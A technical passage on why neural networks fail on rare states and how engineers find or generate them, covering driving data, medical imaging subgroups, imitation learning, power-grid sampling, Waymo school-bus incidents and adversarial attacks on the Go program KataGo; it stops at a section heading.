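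In a simplified example, one training sample in 1,000 shows a dangerous state. Each dangerous sample pushes a single weight up by 1, and each ordinary sample pushes it up or down by 1 at random. A batch of 1,000 samples then contains about one useful push, while the random pushes typically add up to about 32 in either direction. The useful pushes match the typical noise only at about a million samples, when each totals about 1,000. If an engineer removes the ordinary samples, the random pushes disappear, and 1,000 recordings are enough to supply one useful push on average.

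In the published version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a general form of this result. Let $\rho$ be the share of dangerous samples, $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ the variance of the estimate from all samples, and $\sigma^2_{\text{danger}}$ its variance when the ordinary samples count as zero. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{danger}}.$$

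If one sample in a million is dangerous, ignoring the others reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million. The proof assumes that the effects of ordinary samples average to zero and that the squared size of a sample's effect does not depend on whether the sample is dangerous.

These assumptions fit different stages of training. Liu and Feng argue that the second holds best at the start, when the weights are random. But the network is still learning to drive from ordinary samples then, so their effects don't average to zero. Later, when the network handles ordinary samples well, their effects shrink and so does the noise. Liu and Feng add that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice. Their theorem explains how ordinary data can obscure a rare signal, but the factor of $1/\rho$ doesn't measure how large this effect is in real training.

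The curse also gets worse as a system improves, because its failures become rarer. Liu and Feng report that in object recognition, common examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one.

Crash recordings alone would not make a good training set, because they don't show which actions prevent a crash. Liu and Feng therefore count near misses as dangerous samples too. They also point out that any uneventful part of a crash recording should count as ordinary data.

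### Hidden subgroups in medical images

In medicine, a radiologist can label a subgroup in the test images that the training labels ignored, which lets researchers measure how a network performs on it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues did this for three kinds of X-ray in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a class contains unrecognised subgroups that may affect a model's performance. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers several kinds of tumour that look different.

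For hip fractures, the table gives sensitivity, the share of fractures the network found. For the other two tasks, it gives the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task and measure | Subgroup | Share of abnormal cases | Result for subgroup | Result for whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | Subtle fractures | 6% | 0.900 | 0.981 |
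| Hip fracture, sensitivity | Cervical fractures | 13% | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | With chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | Without chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Bone and joint abnormality, AUC | Metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Bone and joint abnormality, AUC | Degenerative disease | 43% | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The hip network missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about 7 of those were cervical fractures, which lie in the neck of the thigh bone. Its overall AUC of 0.994 did not show which kinds of fracture it missed.

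The result for collapsed lungs is more worrying because the network did much worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. An untreated collapse can be fatal, while patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, are already receiving care. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the gap to the drain, which is easy to see and appears in most of the positive images, so the network could score well by recognising it.

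A radiologist discovered this subgroup by looking through the network's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method that groups images by the network's internal features and compares the groups' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error group. The method did not separate the subgroups in the bone and joint images.

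Later work confirms that such subgroups are hard to find. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), patients' recorded information often doesn't match the cases in which a network fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. It also points out that grouping images by a network's internal features may miss a failing group. Networks are trained to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so the features may no longer contain the property that defines the group.

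Error rates can differ widely even between recorded groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that, in a dataset of 6,800 eye images, the share of retinopathy cases missed differed by 43% between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and by 3% between men and women. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark relevant subgroups in the test data and evaluate each one separately. This only works for groups that someone has thought to record.

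### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Unlike a network that diagnoses X-rays, a driving network affects its own next input, because its steering changes what the cameras record. In imitation learning, a network learns to act by copying an expert, for example by predicting how a human driver steered in each recorded situation. A small steering error moves the car to a position that the expert rarely or never occupied. The network has little training data for that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

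Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the network chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and the task has $T$ steps. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate and not a perturbation budget.) In the worst case, the network never recovers from its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils all $T-t+1$ steps from there on. The expected number of spoiled steps is

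$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2.$$

If a mistake spoils its own step and every later one, an error rate of 0.1% per step leads to an expected 4.9 spoiled steps in a 100-step task. In a 200-step task, the expected number is 18.8, almost four times as many for a task twice as long. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number for 100 steps would be 0.1. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds.

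The quadratic growth is a worst case, although Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks reach it. They also show that the loss grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake and the network has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. A drift of ten centimetres is easy to correct on a wide, straight road, but may not be on an icy bend. Growth can also be faster than quadratic when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. A proof in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) uses a system in which a small deviation grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a limit.

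More recordings of the expert can lower $\varepsilon$, but they add few examples of recovery because the expert rarely needs to recover. Methods such as DAgger therefore record what the expert would do in states the network itself has reached.

### Causes other than rarity

In 2022, Liu and Feng called the rarity of safety-critical events in complex driving environments the "root cause" of the safety problem in automated driving. In the 2024 version, they wrote only that this rarity presents "significant challenges", a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

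Networks do not always do worst on the rarest cases, which suggests that rarity is not the root cause of their errors. In the bone and joint X-rays, the network did best on metal hardware, which appeared in 11% of abnormal images, and worst on degenerative disease, which appeared in 43%. Degenerative changes are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Adding more images labeled the same way would repeat the error. The hip network found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which had only 29 cases, but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which had 81.

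The training objective can be at fault as well. A network that recognises chest drains reduces its loss on most images of collapsed lungs, and the objective does not penalise it for using the wrong evidence. The network trained to separate two spheres still made errors close to typical points after 50 million examples, even though the task had no rare class. Imitation learning rewards agreement with the expert in the states the expert visits, but safety depends on the states the network reaches.

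Some failures come from missing sensor information. If a parked van completely hides a child, the camera image can be the same as when no child is there, and no amount of training data will help a network tell the two situations apart. The network can only learn to slow down beside every parked van. Liu and Feng acknowledge that on-board sensors have a limited range and blind spots, and they suggest roadside sensors and communication between vehicles as ways to make dangerous events rarer.

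Accident records also point to conditions that are not rare. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving generally had a lower chance of an accident in similar situations. Dawn, dusk and turning were exceptions, according to *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*. Dawn and dusk occur daily and cars turn on almost every trip, so driving data should contain many examples of all three. The accidents could still have involved rare combinations within these conditions, and accident records don't show what data a car's network was trained on.

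*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is relevant to the related claim that ordinary data add little. It tested the driving model Alpamayo R1 in simulated scenes with roadworks, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complex intersections, where the model's actions determined what happened next. Without further training, the model collided in 58.8% of the scenes. After training on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories, it collided in 11.1%, and when the researchers added recordings of rare events, it collided in none.

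Most of the reduction in collisions came from training on the random trajectories, although this training may have helped partly by adapting the model to the simulator. The effect of the rare events is uncertain because the rates correspond to about 18 scenes, so adding the first set reduced collisions only from two to none. At 95% confidence, zero collisions in 18 scenes are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 15%. When the researchers added rare events from a second source, the model had one collision. The average driving score also improved most with the random trajectories, rising from 0.534 to 0.716, and then rose to 0.764 with the first set of rare events.

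To test whether missing data caused a particular failure, an engineer can add correctly labelled examples of the state where it occurred and retrain the network. If a sufficiently large network still fails in that state, the cause is probably the objective or the sensors.

### Measures of coverage

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests execute. Researchers adapted this idea to networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test set:

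$$\text{NC}=\frac{\big|\{n:\ f_n(x)>t\ \text{for some test input } x\}\big|}{N},$$

where $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$, $t$ the threshold and $N$ the number of neurons. The measure can reach 100% with very little testing. In the small grid network, it only requires each of the 150 neurons to turn on once, so the tests can miss almost all of their on/off combinations. The measure also ignores whether the network's answers are right and whether the test inputs resemble anything in the operating domain.

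Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether higher neuron coverage leads to better networks after retraining. They altered images from four datasets, for example by rotating or blurring them, and collected the ones a network misclassified. Some activated neurons that the existing data had not, while others added no coverage. Retraining on the images that increased coverage gave no significant advantage on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. None of the measures improved steadily as coverage rose. Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss also found significantly more failures than a search guided by coverage.

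The experiment gives engineers no reason to choose retraining data by neuron coverage, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two sets of images were equally useful. The experiment also didn't test whether neuron coverage can reveal that a whole type of situation is missing, because all the images were alterations of existing ones.

Scenario coverage describes the situations in the data, without reference to the network's neurons. Yildiz and colleagues at Stanford University and the robotics company Nuro developed SCOUT, which identifies 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The types come from a large American study of everyday driving. The researchers first trained a large image-and-text model to label short driving scenes, then used it to label 80,000 more. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce these labels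 from features the car's perception system had already computed. It takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

SCOUT found 79% of the labelled conflicts, and 82% of the conflicts it reported matched the labels. A mostly automatic annotation program produced these labels, which the researchers treated as human ones. Both figures are averages over four broad groups of conflicts, so they can be high even if SCOUT seldom recognises a rare type.

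Even perfect labels would show only which of the listed conflicts a dataset contains, not whether the car responded correctly, how close it came to a collision, or whether the same conflict appears at night and in rain. The list describes conflicts that human drivers had, so it may omit situations that arise only from an automated car's mistakes.

Yildiz and colleagues describe other tools that address some of these gaps. GUARD uses a statistical model instead of a fixed grid to divide the range of possible scenarios. It also estimates where an outcome crosses a set threshold, which is closer to measuring coverage near a boundary. PhysCov combines a vehicle's dynamics with its sensor readings to estimate the region that matters for the vehicle's movement during a test drive. Many such tools are hard to transfer between systems because they depend on a particular simulator or an explicit model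 of the surroundings.

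## Ways of collecting or generating the missing states

Once engineers know which states a dataset lacks, they must then obtain correctly labelled examples of them. If a simulator can label any state, the main difficulty is choosing which states to simulate. Systems that act on their surroundings, such as cars, also need examples of recovering from their own mistakes and of dangerous behaviour by others.

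### Sampling near the true boundary

*Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (Thams, Venzke and colleagues, 2018) shows how few operating points lie near the edge of the safe region. Its 14-bus grid has five generators, and changing their outputs in steps of 1 MW gives about 2.5 million operating points for a single pattern of demand. The researchers required a damping ratio of at least 3%. Only 1,457 points, or 0.06%, had a ratio between 2.75% and 3.25%, and those are enough to trace the edge. But an engineer has to simulate a point to learn its damping ratio, and a 162-bus grid has about $7\times10^{29}$ points at the same spacing.

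Venzke and colleagues therefore start by excluding regions that cannot contain a safe point. They use a relaxation, a looser set of constraints that every feasible operating point and some infeasible ones satisfy. Any point that violates the relaxation is therefore infeasible. The points that satisfy it form a convex region, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The method has five steps.

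1. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each input can take under the relaxation, and narrow the input ranges to match.
2. Draw a random point and find the closest point that satisfies the relaxation. If the two differ, place a plane through the closest point, at right angles to the line between them, and discard everything on the random point's side.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, drawing only from the space that is left.
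4. Draw 10,000 points from the remaining space and run the power-flow calculations. For each unsafe point, search for the nearest safe one and add both to the dataset.
5. Fit a normal distribution to the safe points, halve its spread, and draw and label 100,000 more points from it.

In the two-generator square, suppose step 2 draws the point (0.9, 0.9) and the closest point that satisfies the relaxation is (0.6, 0.7). The plane is then the line $0.3x_1+0.2x_2=0.32$, and this single calculation removes the 27% of the square above it. If a point above the line satisfied the relaxation, every point on the straight segment from (0.6, 0.7) to it would too. Points on that segment just past (0.6, 0.7) would be closer to (0.9, 0.9), which contradicts (0.6, 0.7) being the closest point.

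On the 162-bus grid with 29 inputs, step 1 left 0.022% of the original volume. Another 394 planes reduced the remaining fraction to $6\times10^{-10}$ of the original volume, so a random draw from the original ranges would land in the remaining space about once in 1.7 billion attempts. Random sampling found no safe points even within that space, and step 4's search for the nearest safe point found the first ones. About 18% of the points from step 5 were safe. The finished dataset had 121,358 points, of which 23.2% were safe.

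A network trained only on the boundary points from step 4 classified 31.9% of test points correctly, compared with 93.4% after training on the full dataset. Calling every point unsafe would have scored about 77%. The full training set was also about five times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the points' position. On a 39-bus grid with similar constraints, training on boundary points alone gave 80.4% accuracy and training on the full set gave 81.0%, but calling every point safe would have scored about 75%.

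The 93.4% result also supports the suspicion that the network Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis verified on this dataset was too small or too heavily pruned. Their network had three layers of 100 neurons and scored 90.5%, while the one that scored 93.4% had five layers of 290.

### A test of boundary samples

Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, tested whether points near the boundary improve a classifier. They combined the separating planes with directed walks, a technique from Thams and colleagues. Each walk starts at a feasible point. The program changes each generator's output slightly to measure how the damping ratio responds, then moves the operating point in the direction that brings the ratio closest to 3%. The steps become smaller as the walk approaches the boundary. When the ratio is between 2.75% and 3.25%, the program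 saves the point and checks neighbouring points 1 MW away.

On the 162-bus grid, 79% of the points in the resulting dataset lay in this band, compared with 3.5% of an evenly spread sample. The researchers trained decision trees, which classify a point through a short series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs. They used 10,000 points from each of three sampling methods and set a quarter aside for testing. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with false positives and false negatives.

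| Training points | F1 on evenly spread test points | F1 close to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Drawn from a normal distribution fitted near the boundary | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Directed walks | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Testing only on evenly spread points would show almost no difference between the three trees. Training on boundary points improved the score where errors were most common, without lowering it elsewhere. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the test points close to the boundary came from the same method as the directed-walk training points. The trees were also limited to a depth of five, so a neural network might gain more or less from the better data. The F1 score weights false alarms and accepted unsafe points equally.

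Targeted sampling from a fitted normal distribution can go wrong. On a 39-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues fitted the distribution to only 110 points, and the resulting tree scored 0.64 near the boundary, slightly below the 0.67 of the tree trained on evenly spread points. The true boundary's shape was too complicated for one cloud of points to follow, so much of the extra data ended up in the wrong place.

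The proportion of safe and unsafe points mattered too. One run of the directed walks produced an unbalanced dataset, and a tree trained on it scored 0.59 near the boundary. Resampling the same data to include equal numbers of both classes raised the score to 0.85.

Directed walks also follow only one quantity, in this case damping. Many of the errors that remained at well-damped points involved other operating limits, such as voltage limits. A grid can fail in several ways, and engineers need a measure of distance for each one they want to explore.

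### Examples of recovery

DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets a network drive so that the developer can collect the states it reaches through its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues first train a network to copy an expert's demonstrations. The network then drives, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches. The developer adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new network on all of them, and repeats the process. The developer finally keeps the version that performs best in validation, which may not be the last one.

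In early rounds, the expert can make some of the driving decisions, because a poorly trained network would otherwise spend much of its time in situations that a better one never encounters.

The mathematical guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, the best network's total extra cost is at most about

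$$u\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

plus a constant, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states collected over all rounds. Consider again the 100-step task with an error rate of 0.1%. If the expert can correct any mistake at a cost of five spoiled steps, the first term is $5\times100\times0.001=0.5$. A network that never recovers from its first mistake spoils 4.9 steps on average. If even the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

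The error rate may also rise when DAgger adds new states, because the network has to fit a wider range of situations. The guarantee is useful only if some network of the chosen type can learn all of these situations well.

Ross and colleagues tested the method in the racing game Super Tux Kart. After 15 rounds, the network no longer fell off the track. Adding more laps of expert driving didn't help in the same way.

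An unfinished network can drive off the track in a game without doing harm, but one learning to drive a real car would need a safety driver or a simulator. The expert's labels may also be less reliable than ordinary demonstrations, because it is hard to judge how far to turn the wheel without feeling the car respond.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo avoided both problems in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) by adding artificial mistakes to recorded drives. They shifted the car's position and heading partway along a recorded path and computed a smooth path back to the original route. The network could then learn to recover from mistakes that no driver had made. Some altered paths involved collisions or driving off the road, so the researchers added training penalties for both.

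ChauffeurNet reports that copying 30 million recorded examples was not enough for complex situations. After artificial mistakes and extra penalties were added to training, the network handled such situations in simulation and drove a real car. A weakness of this approach is that the developers decide which mistakes to add. For example, training on cases where the car is shifted half a metre to one side does not give a network practice at correcting its misjudgement of an oncoming lorry's speed. DAgger would record that mistake if the network made it while the expert was labelling.

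### Importance weights

Some dangers come from other road users. A simulator can make them frequent, but the failure rate in the simulation is then no longer the failure rate on the road. Importance weights correct for the difference. If an event $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ in the simulator, its weight is $p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated failure probability over $N$ simulated encounters is

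$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, and engineers raise this to 1 in 10 in the simulator. Each dangerous encounter then has a weight of $0.0001/0.1=0.001$. In 1,000 simulated encounters, about 100 are dangerous. If the tested car crashes in 20 of these and in none of the others, the estimate is

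$$\frac{20\times0.001}{1000}=0.00002,$$

or 2 crashes per 100,000 encounters. Without the weights, the crash rate would appear to be 2%, which is 1,000 times too high. With natural frequencies, engineers would need about a million encounters to see 20 crashes.

The formula works only if the simulator can produce every event that leads to a failure in real traffic. Suppose pedestrians who step out from behind a van cause one more crash per 100,000 encounters, but the simulator contains no such pedestrians. The estimate stays at 2 per 100,000 when the true rate is 3, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

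The choice of $q$ also determines how much time the method saves. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that the ideal simulator would generate only failures, in their natural proportions. One sample would then give the exact probability of failure, but building such a simulator requires already knowing that probability. Engineers usually approximate this simulator by adjusting $q$ over several rounds to make failures more likely.

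Sarkar and Czarnecki instead model why a driver behaves dangerously. In their scenario, a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. The modelled driver has three goals: keeping a safe distance, leaving enough time before a possible collision, and making fast progress. A parameter for each goal determines whether the driver pursues it, ignores it or acts against it. The signs of the three parameters give eight types of behaviour, such as cutting in fast and close with little time to spare. A search finds the type that causes the most dangerous events and then refines the parameters within it.

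This method was about 10,000 times faster than random sampling and 33% faster than the usual adaptive method. Engineers can also use it to see which kind of driver causes the failures. But the scenario has only two vehicles and one manoeuvre. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each of 20 choices during a drive multiplies its weight by either 2 or ½, the final weight can range from about a millionth to about a million, so a few simulated drives can dominate the estimate.

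### Dense learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles in a simulation to make dangerous manoeuvres at moments when these would test the automated car. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves its actions through rewards. Because critical moments are rare in driving (the "curse of rarity"), dense learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together.

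The other vehicles drive normally most of the time, so the weights have to correct for only a few altered decisions. The researchers tested a real automated car on tracks where it responded to simulated traffic. They report that this method estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

Dense learning trained the vehicles that carry out the test and left the tested car's driving system unchanged. The speed-up therefore doesn't show whether the car would become safer if its developers trained it on the same scenes. Testing the safety of automated vehicles is also a common goal in the wider literature, listed by 73% of the 110 studies of unusual driving situations that Shimanuki and colleagues reviewed.

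### Distorted frequencies in training

Training on scenes with too many dangerous events can make a car overcautious. In the cut-in example, assume that early braking always prevents the crash, unnecessary braking does 1 unit of harm, and a dangerous cut-in without braking does 1,000. Braking early is then worthwhile if the probability of a dangerous cut-in exceeds 0.1%. In real traffic, this probability is 0.01% when there are no other warning signs, so the car should drive on. In the simulator it is 10%, so a network trained there without weighting the examples would learn to brake every time.

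Importance weights can prevent this. If developers multiply each example's loss by its weight, the 100 dangerous encounters in a batch of 1,000 count as only 0.1 of an encounter in total. That matches the average number of dangerous encounters in 1,000 real ones, but the network learns from 100 different examples. If the developers want a more cautious car, they can raise the penalty for a crash and leave the frequencies correct.

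To calculate the weights, developers have to know how often dangerous behaviour occurs. Liu and Feng say this is especially hard for events with a probability of around one in a million, where a small absolute error can be fatal. Overestimating the probability leads to overcautious driving, and underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

### Generated scenes and world models

Engineers used to have to build each road and program each vehicle in a simulator. A world model learns from recordings how a scene develops in response to a car's actions, and it can generate the matching camera images. Nvidia released its Cosmos models for this purpose in 2025. In February 2026 Waymo presented a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates camera images and the distance measurements of a laser scanner. Developers can use it to create scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely recorded,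 such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

There is some evidence that generated scenes improve parts of a driving system. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, report that adding generated videos to real training data improved the detection of lanes and objects. But better detection on a test set doesn't establish that a car will have fewer collisions. *OpenLongTail*, the July 2026 study of training on rare events, did measure collisions, but in simulation and in only about 18 scenes. A convincing test would be to train two copies of a driving system on equally large datasets, one with generated scenes and one without, and compare their failures on real roads or in recordings that neither the system nor the world model had used.

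Errors in the simulator can cause errors in the network. Suppose a simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 12 metres, but the real car needs 19 metres on a wet road. The simulator will label a gap of 15 metres as safe, and the network will learn to accept it. Testing in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake. World models can make such errors harder to notice, because a video can look realistic even when a vehicle's movement is physically wrong. The errors are most likely in unusual situations, where developers have few recordings for comparison.

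A generator also cannot supply a situation that neither its developers nor its training data suggest. A developer can ask for an elephant, for example, but only if someone has thought of it. Random variation and automated search widen the range of scenes, but only within the objects and behaviours the generator can produce. Shimanuki and colleagues add that leading companies keep much of their method secret, so outsiders cannot easily check which situations their simulations leave out.

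### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car moving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by late November.

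Waymo updated its software by 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded the software change and did not require owners to return any cars. The Austin district reported further violations after the update, and in December it worked with Waymo to collect recordings of the district's buses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026, by which time the count of violations in Austin had passed 20.

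The record shows that at least one correction was incomplete, but not that the cars lacked training data. Stopped school buses are common on school days, and Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles. The perception system may have missed the stop arm, the planning system may have chosen the wrong action after the arm was recognised, or the bus may have started signalling when the car was already too close. More pictures of buses would help with the first problem but might do little for the other two.

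The number of violations is also a poor measure of whether the updates helped, because it depends on how often the cars meet stopped buses. If the cars illegally pass 2% of 500 stopped buses in one month and 1% of 1,000 in the next, the count is 10 both times even though the rate has halved. To judge each update, investigators would need the number of encounters before and after it, along with the software version in each car. To judge whether the recordings from December helped, they would also need to know whether Waymo trained on them and what else it changed at the same time.

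## Whether a correction holds against new attacks: experiments in Go

Outsiders could not judge Waymo's software updates because they did not know how often its cars met stopped school buses. In the board game Go, researchers can retrain a program, train a new attacker against it and count how often the attacker wins over hundreds of games. These experiments directly test whether a correction also works on failures that were not used in training.

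### Why Go favours the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually with 19 lines in each direction. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

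Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because defence should be easier there than almost anywhere else. The best programs play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Unlike in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness don't conflict, because beating an attacker is part of playing well. Correct labels are also easy to get, because the rules determine who has won.

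The experiments use KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he had a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

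KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then repeatedly follows a promising line of play to a new position, evaluates that position with the network and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a visit. With one visit per move, KataGo plays the network's first choice. More visits make it play better but more slowly.

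Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network from December 2023 needed only 64 visits per move to play better than any human ever has. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports KataGo's speed as 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If each variation counts as one visit, a search of 65,536 visits takes about 50 seconds.

### The cyclic attack

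Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a neural network solely to beat KataGo. The attacker has about 1 million weights, compared with 47 million in the KataGo network it faced. It plays against a copy of KataGo whose weights never change, and it trains only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the attacker looks ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict the replies. It cannot read KataGo's weights or compute gradients through them, so the attack needs less access than PGD.

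An attacker with random weights would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved on to a later version or allowed KataGo more visits.

The first attacker trained in this way tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But when they trained another attacker against the protected program, it learned a different strategy, which they called the cyclic attack.

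In a cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties until the whole ring can be captured, which usually decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

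KataGo could save the ring by first capturing the group inside it, which has few liberties. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur asked to take over at the right moment would make the correct move virtually every time. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs, and it beats KataGo only because of a specific fault in KataGo.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

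### Retraining on cyclic positions

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of these games from handwritten positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo played both sides to the end, and the network learned from the result which side had been winning. As online players found other arrangements of the ring, the developers added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

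The retraining worked well against the original attacker. The researchers' web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that attacker without search, and all 50 test games with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against retrained versions of KataGo. The updated attacker still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

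Tseng and colleagues later attacked two networks that had received more retraining. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. The last column gives the total compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train that version of KataGo.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by attacker | Attacker's share of computing |
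|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, not retrained | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, not retrained | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
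| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The results for the May 2024 network show most clearly how a fixed attack differs from an adaptive one. In February 2024, KataGo's developers had added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (days on one V100 processor), after which it won three games out of four against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Tests with only the two earlier attackers would have missed this weakness.

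At that search depth, the adaptive attackers' success rate rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%, while KataGo's total adversarial training grew almost fivefold. This suggests that simply continuing this kind of retraining was not removing the weakness. It doesn't mean that retraining made KataGo weaker, because the attackers were trained differently and chance probably affected their results.

### The gift attack

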